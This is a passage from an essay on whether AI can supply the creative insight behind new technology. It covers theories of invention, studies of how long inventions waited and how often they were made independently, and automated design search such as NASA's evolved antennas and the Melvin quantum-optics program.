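# Can AI supply the creative insight behind new technology?

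## The question and the terms it turns on

Creative insight in technology is the step of having an idea for a new and useful device or method that no routine application of a known method would have produced. Engineers also work out loads, choose materials, draw, test and revise, but this work starts from an idea, and for most of history that idea came from a person. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have wanted to change this from the start. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which often counts as the birth of the field, listed creativity, invention and discovery among its aims, according to *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) by the philosopher Margaret Boden. Seventy years later, it is still an open question whether AI systems can supply the new ideas that technological progress depends on, and whether those ideas become things people can use.

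The answer matters a great deal because of an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (many later writers give the year as 1966). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He also conceded that machines were ahead in routine calculation while "man has the advantage in imagination" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving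 John Good’s*).

That concession creates a difficulty for the argument, because an intelligence explosion needs both the routine and the inventive parts of "designing machines". Good's definition stipulates that the machine surpasses people at everything, which includes inventing, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can build a machine that invents. Later writers were slow to take up that question. Hein and Condat (2018), in *Can Machines Design?*, remarked with some surprise that well-known writers on advanced AI such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had paid little attention to whether machines can design things at all.

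Current forecasts rest on the same assumption, though more openly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Import AI 455* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, that AI systems are about to start building themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his odds that a system will train a more powerful successor with no human involved as 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that people outside the technology have so far had to come up with the ideas that go back into it. In a later issue, *Import AI 467* (2026), he said the key question is whether AI systems can have creative research ideas of their own, and he found evidence pointing both ways. If they can, Clark's early dates become much easier to believe. If they can't, human ideas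 remain a bottleneck, meaning an input whose shortage holds back the whole process however plentiful the other inputs are, and AI would speed up only the work around the ideas.

### What counts as creative

Psychologists mostly define a creative product as one that is both new and useful. Dean Simonton, in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2012), calls this by far the most common definition, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), it is so widely accepted that psychologists call it the standard definition. Both conditions are needed to exclude random strings of letters, which can be new but are examples of what Kant called "original nonsense", and well-made copies, which can be useful but aren't new.

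Simonton wanted a third condition, taken from patent law, that an invention must not be obvious. A patent office rejects an invention that would be obvious to a person skilled in the field, even if it is new and useful. This condition matters for technology because routine engineering can meet the other two. An engineer who scales up a pump from a handbook formula may produce a size that nobody has made before and that a customer finds useful, but the work involves no insight.

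In engineering, it makes sense to call a product "useful" if it is effective as a means to its intended end, whether that end is good, bad or neither. A nerve agent can then be as inventive as a vaccine. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this account of usefulness to Paisley Livingston, as a reply to philosophers who object that creative products need not be useful because ingenious instruments of torture look creative and have no value.

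Some philosophers go further and hold that something is creative only if an agent made it, since a snowflake can be new and beautiful but nobody calls it creative. On that view, a computer might invent new technologies without being creative, if it isn't an agent. Boden treats this as a philosophical question and sets it aside. Technology forecasters can do the same, because how well a new battery works doesn't depend on who or what invented it.

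Boden calls an idea psychologically creative (P-creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative (H-creative) if nobody has had it before. Newton's calculus was P-creative even if Leibniz invented it first. Her machine examples include BACON, a family of programs that, from the 1970s on, rediscovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from experimental data recorded centuries earlier. She also credits an AI program of the early 1980s with the design of a three-dimensional silicon chip that won a patent, which is a claim to H-creativity. Technology advances only through H-creative ideas. Rediscoveries are still evidence of ability if the system didn't already have the answer in its materials, but that is hard to establish for a system trained on much of what people have written.

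BACON found its answers itself, but its programmers had chosen the question when they set it up to look for mathematical relationships, the simplest first. Critics argued that the real achievement of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all.

### Three ways of having an idea

Boden sorts creative ideas by how they come about. The simplest way is to combine familiar things that nobody had put together. For example, a hybrid car combines a petrol engine and an electric motor in one drivetrain, and both were old technologies by the time somebody made this work.

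Another way is exploration. Every established style of thinking has elements and rules that together fix a range of possibilities, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Engineers have a close equivalent in the design space, the set of all designs that a given set of parts and rules can describe. Someone who varies the length, twist and thickness of the blades on a three-bladed wind turbine is exploring a design space. The best blade in that space may be surprising and worth a lot of money, even though the rules already allowed it.

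Transformation changes the rules themselves. Boden's usual example is the chemist August Kekulé. Chemists of his time thought molecules like benzene were open strings, and he proposed that benzene's carbon atoms form a ring. The jet engine is an example from engineering. Aircraft designers in the 1920s worked in a space of designs where a piston engine turned a propeller. Tuning within that space could not produce an engine that burns fuel in a continuous stream of compressed air and drives the aircraft forward with the exhaust.

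Boden resists ranking transformation as the only real creativity. She points out that even great scientists mostly explore, and that Crick and Watson spent most of their careers exploring spaces that rare transformations had opened. She also admits that the border between exploration and transformation is blurred. Any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was fundamental. People who argue about whether an AI system has "really" transformed a field are often arguing about that judgement.

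### From idea to use

An idea for a device has to go through three stages before it matters to anyone but its author. The first is a technological concept, the basic arrangement of parts and physical effects meant to do the device's job. The second is a working device, a physical object that does the job at least once. The third is a practical product, which works reliably and cheaply enough for people to choose it over the alternatives.

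Human-powered flight is a good case to follow because progress on it stalled. Kazakçı (2014), in *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence*, compares Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of a flying machine with the Daedalus, an aircraft that NASA researchers and engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built about five hundred years later. Kazakçı argues that Leonardo imagined the machine centuries before anyone could build it. That is true of the goal but less true of the technological concept, since Leonardo mostly had his pilots flap their wings, while the Daedalus has a fixed wing and a propeller that the pilot turns with pedals. Leonardo lacked a correct idea of how the machine would stay up, as well as any material light enough to build it from.

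With the right concept and modern materials, the device worked. In 1988 a champion cyclist pedalled the Daedalus about 115 kilometres over the sea from Crete to the shore of Santorini. Human-powered flight never became practical transport, because an aircraft that needs an elite athlete and calm weather to carry one person and no luggage can't compete with a ferry. But with an engine in place of the pilot's legs, the same arrangement of fixed wing and propeller reached the third step and became an industry.

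### Search, language models and evaluators

Most attempts to get ideas out of machines use some mixture of three things, and the words for them will come up constantly.

An evolutionary search is modelled on breeding. The programmer writes a design as a list that a computer can alter, such as the dimensions of a turbine blade at twenty points along its length. The program makes hundreds of these lists at random, scores each one and keeps the best as parents. It then makes a new generation by copying the parents with small random changes and by joining part of one parent's list to part of another's. It repeats the scoring and breeding for as many rounds as the budget allows. Boden notes in IAI's *AI artificial imagination* that engineers use such programs to design engines. How much the designs can change depends on which alterations the programmer permits. Boden compares two artists who bred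 images this way. William Latham allowed only modest changes, such as a shift in a number, and got pictures he could never have imagined that still looked like his own work. Karl Sims let the program nest one whole image-making program inside another, and got images with no family resemblance to their parents, so nobody could steer them for long.

A language model is an AI system that developers train on a very large amount of text by making it predict which fragment of a word comes next. After each prediction, training slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right fragment more likely. The finished model can continue any text, including one that opens with an engineering problem, and developers usually train it further by rewarding answers that solve problems or that people prefer. If someone asks it for a pump with no moving parts, it writes a proposal, or computer code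 that draws one. A second request will probably produce a different proposal, because the model normally picks each fragment partly by chance. It can propose anything that words or code can describe, so nobody has to lay out a design space in advance. In 2009 Boden thought combination, the easiest kind of creativity for people, was the hardest for machines, because programs lacked the huge store of everyday knowledge that people use to judge which combinations are worth considering further. Training on text has supplied a good part of that knowledge, but it is much less clear whether it has supplied the ability to make that judgement.

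An evaluator is whatever scores a proposed design: a physical test, a computer simulation, a program that checks a proof, or a human judge. Its scores determine which designs survive, so its errors carry over into the result. Some evaluators are quick and exact, such as a computer check that a program has sorted a list. Others, such as drug trials, take years. Sometimes nobody can say in advance what a good answer would look like, which is why Sims picked his images by eye. Boden concludes that the hard part is getting a machine to recognise value, and that getting it to change its own rules is easy by comparison. Kazakçı adds that methods for evaluating alternatives need some alternatives to work on, and at the start of a truly new design there are none.

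Boden describes an experiment in which a team at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to find circuits that oscillate, meaning that they produce a regularly repeating signal. The team tested each candidate in real hardware instead of a simulation. The winning circuit turned out to be a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor and modified it. Critics had argued that a program can never acquire a new kind of sensor, because its programmer has already fixed what it can respond to. Boden takes the circuit as proof that they were wrong, which seems fair, since nobody had put radio waves into the design space. The search had found a new physical effect and a working device, but the circuit's behaviour also depended on the order in which the team had set some switches and on a soldering iron left plugged in on a workbench, so there was no reason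 to expect it to work in another room.

Three questions that people tend to ask together should be kept separate: whether AI can find an idea, whether it can make the idea practical, and whether that would accelerate AI itself. The Sussex circuit is some evidence that AI can find an idea, but not that it can make one practical. Even if AI could clearly do both, its own progress might not accelerate. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but still rejects an intelligence explosion, partly because good ideas tend to get harder to find the longer people look.

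## How new technologies come about

The more invention depends on new ideas, the more AI could contribute by supplying them. People who study invention tend to give more credit to patient testing and to the parts and knowledge an inventor starts with, whereas popular histories give most of the credit to a moment of insight.

### Linking a need to an effect

In the 1920s and 1930s a group of American writers described invention as a process rather than the work of great men of genius. One of them, Abbott Payson Usher, still put an act of insight at its centre. He drew on experiments in which chimpanzees used a nearby stick to get fruit they couldn't otherwise reach. Usher thought insight comes when luck, or a long run of trial and error, puts everything needed for the solution in front of one person. In *The structure of invention* (2007), the economist W. Brian Arthur called this "frustratingly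 vague".

Arthur's own account starts from effects. An effect is something that happens reliably in nature, such as radio waves bouncing off metal, whether or not anyone has a use for it. A principle is the idea of using an effect for a purpose, such as finding distant aircraft by sending out radio pulses and detecting the echoes. For Arthur, inventing a technology means linking a purpose to an effect through a principle that is new to that purpose. His "base principle" is another name for the technological concept.

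By this test radar was an invention, because it used a new principle, whereas the older way to detect aircraft beyond the horizon was to listen for them. James Watt's steam engine was only an improvement, because it added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's engine but kept the same principle. Arthur admits that some cases are hard to classify, as Boden did for her transformations, and that an improvement like Watt's can matter more to the economy than a pure invention.

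Some inventors start with a need that existing methods don't meet and look for an effect that would meet it. Others come across an effect and see a use for it. William Perkin, for example, was trying to make quinine when he accidentally made a purple chemical and realised it could be used as a dye.

Once the link is made, the principle still has to be turned into a set of working parts. A jet engine needs a compressor, the compressor needs something to stop air surging backwards, and the turbine blades need cooling. Each part has its own purpose and exploits its own effect, so designing it can mean solving the original problem again on a smaller scale. Arthur therefore calls invention "recursive", and says the layers of parts within parts can go five or six deep. Watt's condenser was a new idea a level or two down. If Arthur is right, it's a mistake to look for one insight per invention,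 because there may be dozens of small ones mixed in with a lot of routine engineering.

### The concept as a shortcut

In *Technology as a Search Problem*, Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, describes invention as a search through every conceivable arrangement of parts, materials and natural effects, nearly all of them useless. He borrows a rough estimate of the number of possibilities from the economist Matt Clancy. Wikipedia lists 272 named equations for regularities in nature. If a technology can use or not use each one, there are 2^272 combinations, more than some estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is an undercount, because it treats all devices that use the same regularities as one.

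There are too many possible designs to check one by one, so inventors need information that rules out large groups of them at once. One bit of information cuts the possibilities in half, so thirty bits are enough to pick one design out of a billion.

In a follow-up essay in Construction Physics, Potter argues that the technological concept rules out many of the possible designs, and that it is almost always the first milestone in the history of an invention. If a device involves thirty yes-or-no design choices, there are about a billion possible designs. A concept that settles twenty of those choices leaves about a thousand. A good workshop can try them all, though none will work if the concept is wrong.

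His cases show what a concept looks like when someone first thinks of it. The physicist Charles Townes worked out the maser, a microwave amplifier that led to the laser, on an envelope while sitting on a park bench. Molecules that carry extra energy release it as radiation when radiation of the right wavelength passes by. Townes imagined feeding a stream of these molecules into a cavity with reflecting walls, so that the radiation would bounce between the walls and gain energy on every pass.

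Chester Carlson wanted a machine that copied documents, so he searched the scientific literature for effects he could use. One was photoconductivity, in which light makes a material conduct electricity. Another was the tendency of fine dust to stick to an electrically charged surface, which a German professor had noticed in 1777. Carlson combined the two in a process called xerography. He would charge a plate all over and project the page onto it, so that light drained the charge from everywhere except under the dark letters. Powder would stick to the remaining charge, and he could then transfer it to paper.

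Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) began with an effect that chemists already used to study samples. Certain atomic nuclei in a magnetic field give off radio signals whose frequency depends on the strength of the field. In a uniform field, every part of the body produces the same frequency, so nobody can tell where a signal came from. Paul Lauterbur was explaining that this ruled out making pictures when he realized that if the field were stronger in some places than in others, the frequency would show where each signal came from.

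Other concepts come from analogies. A filter that catches blood clots is cone-shaped because an oil-industry inventor knew that cones catch sludge in pipelines without blocking the flow. Many inventors start with a concept that others already had. Electric current makes a resistor glow, so the idea of an electric lamp was widely known decades before Thomas Edison worked on one.

These stories deserve some suspicion. Several rest on inventors' memories, and people remember a vivid moment better than months of reading. The stories are also all about successes. Many people must have had exciting ideas that turned out to be useless, but historians rarely write about them. So the cases support the claim that successful inventors start with a concept, but they don't show how often a promising concept turns out to be right.

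### Invention without an inventor

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, tested how far search could get without an inventor. They used logic circuits, which take in 0s and 1s and put out 0s and 1s. Their program usually began with one part, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. They also gave it a list of goals, from simple logical operations to adding two eight-digit binary numbers.

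At each step the program picks two to twelve of the available parts at random and wires them together at random. It works out what the new circuit does for every possible input and compares this with each goal on the list. It keeps the circuit only if it comes closer to some goal than any earlier circuit, or does the same job as an earlier one more efficiently. Each circuit it keeps becomes a sealed part, like a chip, that the program can pick at later steps. The program typically repeats this process 250,000 times.

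No part of this procedure understands arithmetic, yet some versions of the experiment produced a correct 8-bit adder. This is surprising because addition is only one of a huge number of functions that a circuit of that shape could compute. An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs, eight for each number, and 9 outputs for the sum. The inputs can take 2^16 = 65,536 combinations. A function has to specify nine output digits for each combination, or 9 × 65,536 = 589,824 digits altogether. Each digit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^589,824 possible functions, or about 10^177,554. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from his book on technology, Arthur says that writing this number out would take up nearly half the book.

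That figure makes the task look harder than it was. Almost all of those functions have no pattern, and no circuit of reasonable size could compute them, but addition is unusually simple. Potter notes in Construction Physics' *Information and Technological Evolution* that an 8-bit adder takes 68 NAND gates, and by a rough count there are fewer than 10^250 ways to wire up 68 gates. With that many possibilities, a program with 250,000 tries still has no realistic chance, so something else must explain the result.

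The program succeeded because it could build the adder in stages rather than find it all at once. People add long numbers column by column, and in each column they add two digits and whatever they carried over. A full adder is a circuit that does this for one column. Once the program can use a full adder as a single part, it can make a 2-bit adder with a few lucky connections, and then a 3-bit adder from the 2-bit one. When Arthur and Polak deleted the full adder from a list of goals they had chosen for building adders, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

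Trial and error works much faster when there are stepping stones, meaning partial successes that can be recognized and kept. Felin and Singell calculate in *Technology* that someone hitting keys at random on a 50-key typewriter has about one chance in 98 quadrillion of typing the word "technology" in ten strokes. If a bell rang at each correct next letter and the typist could keep those letters, each letter would take 50 strokes on average and the whole word about 500. The bell helps this much because the typist can find the letters one at a time instead of having to get all ten right in a row.

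The program in Arthur and Polak's simulation benefited from their knowledge of which intermediate goals would help, such as that full adders lead to bigger adders. With a list trimmed to goals they considered useful for building adders, it reached an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. With the broad list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach a 4-bit adder. The program did worse when they replaced the intermediate goals with random functions of the same size. Choosing good intermediate goals is a large part of what a clever engineer does, so the simulation still relies on human insight, which Arthur and Polak supplied through the list.

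Arthur reasonably answers that the real world also has a list of needs. People wanted radio for communication, and its parts were then available for radar, so nobody had to foresee radar for those parts to exist. This must be true of many technologies, but it depends on luck, because the parts a future device needs may have no earlier use.

Invention is also easier in the simulated world for other reasons. The program evaluates circuits instantly and without error, and a combination of circuits always does exactly what its wiring implies. That world has no undiscovered effects, whereas Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, names capturing newly discovered phenomena as one of the two ways technology grows, along with recombination.

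The original simulation keeps circuits that only partly meet a goal, such as an adder that gets one digit wrong, so that they can be corrected later. Potter rebuilt the simulation with the help of AI tools and found that discarding these circuits made no real difference to how many goals the program reached, though he notes that his version may differ from the original. If this holds up, progress in the simulation comes mostly from circuits that fully meet a goal.

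### Theory and what to try first

Real inventors don't wire things together at random, as Arthur and Polak concede. Arthur says himself that radar did not come from random variation of 1930s radio circuits. But other theorists of technology lean much harder on trial and error. Roger Koppl and colleagues, in their 2023 book *Explaining Technology*, give an equation for the growth in the number of goods:

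M(t) = M(t−1) + P × Σ α(i) × C(M(t−1), i)

Here M(t) is the number of goods in period t, and C(M(t−1), i) is the number of ways to choose i goods from those of the previous period. The factor α(i) is the share of those combinations that people try, P is the chance that a trial succeeds, and the sum runs over every possible i. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Ten goods give 45 pairs and 120 trios, and twenty goods give 190 pairs and 1,140 trios. In this model, that growth explains why technology advanced slowly for most of history and then accelerated sharply.

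Felin and Singell accept the equation as a description of the long run but think it leaves out the interesting part, which is how people choose what to combine. The term α(i) depends only on how many things someone combines, not on which things. Koppl and colleagues themselves remark that the Wright brothers did not try to build an aeroplane from locomotives, ink pots and mustard seeds, but the equation doesn't explain why. Even 50 parts allow over a quadrillion combinations, which would take more than two billion years to test at one a minute. Felin and Singell conclude that people must have some way of knowing what to try first. They suggest that people form theories about what causes what and use them to choose a few combinations worth testing.

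In 2021, Felin and Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist whose earlier work the equation builds on, made the related point that there is no fixed list of parts to combine. What counts as a usable part depends on a person's theory and purpose, just as the number of things in a room depends on whether one counts a crack in the table or the distance to the window. This is a serious problem for any method that begins by writing down a design space.

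One objection to Felin and Singell is that technology has often run ahead of theory. The historian David Edgerton (2008) points out in *The Shock of the Old* that there was flight before aeronautical engineering, and photography long before any theory of how it worked. But Felin and Singell use "theory" more broadly than academic science. A tinkerer's hunch that silver salts darken in light is enough of a theory to rule out unrelated materials.

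They say that theories direct the search, but they don't explain how people come by good theories, which is what anyone hoping to automate invention would most like to know. Arthur found the same weakness in Usher's view. Still, their argument makes it implausible that faster random search would be enough for invention in general. As further evidence, people who need circuits for addition seldom search for them blindly. According to Wolfram Science, they more often construct the best ones explicitly.

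### The Wright brothers

Both camps cite the Wright brothers, and the details partly support each. When Wilbur and Orville Wright started work in 1899, the concept of a flying machine with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion was nearly a century old. Inventors knew from birds that flight was possible. They agreed that a flying machine needed lifting surfaces, propulsion and some means of control, and they had built many machines that didn't fly.

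The Wrights' most original idea was about control. Wilbur had watched birds and concluded that a pilot could keep an aircraft level by twisting its wings, so that one side got more lift than the other. He saw how to build this while idly twisting a cardboard box. This was clearly an insight, but in Arthur's terms it was one level down, because it concerned a part of a machine whose overall concept came from somebody else.

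The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. They had relied on published figures, including a table by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal and an eighteenth-century number for the pressure of moving air. The pressure number caused most of the error because it was too high by about half. The brothers didn't know this yet, and they spent the autumn of 1901 taking their own measurements instead of building and adjusting more gliders. They built a wind tunnel out of a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end, made balances from hacksaw blades and bicycle-spoke wire, and tested between one and two hundred small metal wings of different shapes. The glider they built from the results in 1902 flew well, and in December 1903 they flew with an engine.

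Potter credits the Wrights' success in large part to their talent for gathering information, and their use of a wind tunnel supports this. With a full-size glider they could test one wing shape per season, while with the tunnel they could test several in a day. The tunnel was a fast evaluator of the kind described in the first section. But to think of building it, they first had to suspect that the numbers everyone used were wrong, and to see that small models would reveal the right ones. This is the kind of reasoning Felin and Singell have in mind. Once the tunnel was built, a machine could have carried out the search for a wing shape.

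The Wrights also had good timing. An aeroplane needs an engine that is powerful for its weight. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* dates such engines to around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for powered flight. People had the concept of the aeroplane for most of a century before these engines existed, and powered flight followed a little over twenty years after the engines arrived.

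### How long ideas go missing

That estimate comes from a study in which Potter asked the same question about a long list of inventions. If most of them appeared soon after they became possible, then a lack of parts and knowledge was the main obstacle. Delays of centuries would mean that no one had thought of the inventions, or at least that no one had cared about them.

In Construction Physics' *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026), Potter asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to estimate how much earlier each of 190 major inventions, nearly all made between 1800 and 1970, could have appeared. The estimates assumed a team of skilled engineers and craftsmen in a well-equipped workshop of the period, with five years to build a working example that did not have to be practical or worth buying. The team could invent one simple precursor along the way and learn from engineering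 experiments, but it could not make new scientific discoveries. The model set aside 24 items, mostly because they were scientific discoveries or lucky accidents. For each of the other 166, it gave an "earliest plausible" date, which assumes some luck, and an "earliest straightforward" date, by which several independent teams would probably have succeeded.

(Roughly) Daily's *Great inventions are never, and great discoveries are seldom, the work of any one mind* quotes the results at length. The earliest plausible date was no more than 50 years before the actual one for 107 of the 166 inventions (64 percent). The straightforward date was no more than 50 years before the actual one for 150 of them (90 percent). The gaps also shrank over time. All 60 inventions made after 1900 had a straightforward date within 50 years of the actual one, and three quarters had one within ten. Measured from the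 earliest plausible date, 30 inventions were more than a century late, including eight that were more than a thousand years late. Medical inventions such as the stethoscope and general anaesthesia had some of the longest delays. Some other late inventions, such as the dandy horse, a wooden forerunner of the bicycle, could have been built in antiquity but would not have been much use then.

All of these dates are a language model's judgments about history. For 20 of the inventions, Potter had the model match its factual claims to sources, looked at the sources himself, and found about 97 percent of the claims accurate. But the model could get every fact right and still be wrong about what held an invention back, and Potter could check that only by comparing some of its answers with his own knowledge. The judgments are also made in hindsight, which makes inventions look easier to build than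 they were. That would make the estimated dates too early and the delays too long, so Potter's main conclusion that delays are mostly short may still hold.

A bigger problem is that the list includes only things that somebody invented. A valuable device that people could have built in 1900, but that nobody has thought of yet, would have the longest delay of all and wouldn't be on the list. So the study can show that most of the ideas people had weren't very late, but not how many ideas they missed.

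### Several inventors at once

An older way to gauge whether insight is scarce is to count how often different people independently have the same idea. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in 1922, according to Heleo, and the sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 in 1961. Merton observed that people had been noticing this pattern independently of one another since at least the early nineteenth century.

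In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Potter checked 190 inventions for rival efforts that seemed independent and used a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. He found such efforts for 105 inventions, and in 72 cases more than one inventor succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each built a jet engine in the 1930s. Potter concludes that the ideas behind inventions are often "in some sense 'obvious'", because inventors who face the same problem have the same materials and effects to draw on.

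Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gives less weight to lists of famous cases, because they show only that simultaneous discovery can happen. Researchers who have tried to measure the rate across a whole field have found that it is low. In a 1966 survey of scientists, 1.2 percent said that somebody had beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 percent over a project's whole life. A study of structural biology found that multiple teams were working independently on 2.9 percent of proteins. In the United States, about 0.02 percent of patent applications led to a formal dispute over who had invented first. Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of occurring to someone else, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody else will publish it within twenty years.

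Both sets of numbers can be right. Potter counted inventions that changed history, many of which solved well-known problems, such as rusting steel or lamps that set off explosions in mines. Clancy's figures cover ordinary papers and patents, most of them on ideas that few people would have bothered to pursue. Clancy also notes that important problems tend to have more independent discoverers. The patent figure is probably too low, since inventors who learn that they have lost a race often drop out before filing. Potter's figures may be somewhat too high, because historians look harder for forgotten rivals when an invention is famous.

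Together with the study of delays, this suggests that insight is not especially scarce when a problem is well known and the parts to solve it have just become available. Several people will probably have the idea within a few decades. Insight is scarcer when nobody has recognised the problem, or when the pieces of the answer belong to groups who don't talk to each other. American mathematicians saw the effect of this separation when the Soviet Union opened up. Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

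Another example is the maser, in which Townes combined ideas from physics and engineering. Physicists had known for more than thirty years that radiation can make molecules release their energy, and engineers knew oscillators that feed their output back into themselves well. The historian Joan Bromberg, whom Potter quotes, thinks nobody combined the two sooner because in 1951 American physicists and engineers didn't yet know enough about each other's work. But Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov soon worked out the same device independently in Moscow, and they shared a Nobel Prize for it with Townes in 1964.

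If most important ideas are nearly obvious to anyone with the right background, an AI may not need genius to have them, but the world would also gain less from it, since people would soon have had the same ideas anyway. The larger gain would come from ideas like the maser, where the necessary physics and engineering had existed for decades but no one person knew both. A language model trained on the writings of physicists and engineers at least starts with both, though to invent the maser Townes also had to see that they belonged together.

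## Automated search for designs with a set goal

Unlike Townes, a machine can sometimes find a new combination of parts without recognising that they belong together. For decades, engineers have used automated search to produce working designs. But people choose the goal, the parts and the scoring before the search starts, so it isn't clear how much of the credit belongs to the search.

### The loop on a small example

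Suppose someone wants to make an open box from a square sheet of card, 30 centimetres on a side, by cutting a square out of each corner and folding up the flaps. The goal is the largest possible volume. If each cut-out square has side x, the box is x deep and its base measures 30 − 2x each way, so the evaluator is

V = x(30 − 2x)²

The program proposes a few values of x at random, say 2, 9 and 12, which score 1,352, 1,296 and 432 cubic centimetres. It drops 12, keeps 2 and 9, and then varies the two it kept. Averaging them gives 5.5, which scores 1,985.5, and a small random change turns 2 into 3, which scores 1,728. In the next round, a small change turns 5.5 into 5.2, which scores about 1,998. The best possible box has x = 5 and holds 2,000.

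Calculus gives the same answer in a few lines, so this problem doesn't need a search. Search is worthwhile when a design has hundreds of adjustable numbers and no simple formula for its score, so each version has to be simulated or physically tested.

Even this simple example shows the main limits of the method. A person chose the goal and decided that one number would describe a box. The program will never propose a round box, or make a lid from the four leftover corners, because x can't describe them. The evaluator also accepts impossible boxes. If the first random batch had included a cut of 25 centimetres, the formula would have given 25 × (−20)² = 10,000, five times the volume of the best real box, and the program would have based new designs on that cut. Nobody can cut four 25-centimetre squares out of a 30-centimetre sheet, but this is so obvious that it's easy to leave out of the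 evaluator.

### Early results

In the early 2000s NASA needed small antennas for Space Technology 5, a mission of three satellites that would measure the Earth's magnetic field. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center, including Jason Lohn and Gregory Hornby, described each candidate as a list of instructions for bending a wire, such as how far to go forward and what angle to turn. A simulator calculated how well the bent wire would send and receive in the directions the mission needed, and the program bred new candidates from the best ones. The results looked like mangled paper clips. The team built and measured some of them, and reported that a pair of evolved antennas was 93 percent efficient, compared with 38 percent for a pair that a contractor had designed by hand. When NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, the team changed the scoring and had a new prototype in about a month. An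 evolved antenna flew in 2006, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, still cites it as an early success. Recognising its value took no special insight, because the mission's requirements already defined what a good antenna was.

In 1996, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex tested candidate circuits on a real chip whose cells a computer could rewire in an instant. His colleagues later also used real hardware to test the circuit that turned into a radio. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1,000-hertz signal from a 10,000-hertz one. He allowed it 100 cells and no clock, the regular pulse by which digital circuits usually keep time. The task was hard because a signal crosses a cell in billionths of a second, while even the faster input signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to repeat.

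After two or three weeks and several thousand generations, one circuit did the job almost perfectly. Fewer than half of its cells mattered. A few of those had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them, so they must have affected the others indirectly, perhaps through the power supply. The design worked badly when he loaded it onto another part of the chip, and it was unreliable outside the narrow range of temperatures in which it had evolved. Thompson had scored every candidate on one corner of one chip at room temperature, so the score did not penalise circuits for depending on those conditions.

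John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, had his programs evolve circuits in SPICE, a simulator that engineers already used. The search started from little more than a wire between an input and an output, and could add resistors, coils and capacitors. One goal was a filter that passes signals below 1,000 hertz and blocks those above 2,000. One of the winning circuits was a ladder of coils and capacitors that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917. By 2003 Koza and his colleagues had counted 21 cases where their method duplicated or infringed a patented invention, and two other results that they considered patentable. They received a patent for an industrial controller in 2005.

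Patent examiners had judged those older inventions not to be obvious, so Koza's results are fairly strong evidence that search can do what patent law counts as inventive work. They are also cleaner evidence than a rediscovery by a language model, because his programs had no old patents to draw on. But Koza picked goals that he knew somebody had reached with ordinary components, an assurance that an inventor in 1917 did not have.

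### Melvin

In 2014, Mario Krenn was a doctoral student in Vienna, working with colleagues on an experiment in quantum optics. They wanted to produce a particular kind of entanglement, a link between particles that makes their measurement results match in ways ordinary physics can't explain. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* describes how they spent months at a blackboard without finding an arrangement of lasers, crystals and mirrors that would work. Krenn then wrote a program called Melvin, which found one overnight.

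Melvin, described in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015), had a set of standard optical parts and a rule for how each changes the light. It placed parts at random in six possible light paths, calculated the quantum state that would come out, and checked whether that state met the user's criteria. If it did, Melvin removed any unnecessary parts and reported the experiment. There were about 10^15 possible configurations. In roughly 150 hours on a notebook computer, Melvin found 51 experiments that produced different kinds of entanglement, including the first feasible design for the state that the Vienna group had wanted.

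Melvin could also add a useful arrangement to its toolbox and then treat it as a single part, much as Arthur and Polak's simulation did with its circuits. Krenn and colleagues tested how much this helped on another task, finding experiments that turn each quantum state in a set into the next and the last back into the first. Without the ability to store arrangements, Melvin found neither a three-state nor an eight-state cycle in 250 hours. With it, Melvin found a three-state cycle in 90 minutes on average and an eight-state cycle in about three and a half hours.

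Some of the designs used parts in unusual ways. For example, the toolbox had no filter for dimming a beam, so Melvin used beam splitters, which send half the light elsewhere. The first experiment took four years to get working in the laboratory, according to Quanta Magazine. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) credits the approach with a dozen new experiments in several laboratories. It also describes a successor, Theseus, that replaces much of the random search with a calculation of which small changes would improve a design.

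### Gravitational-wave detectors

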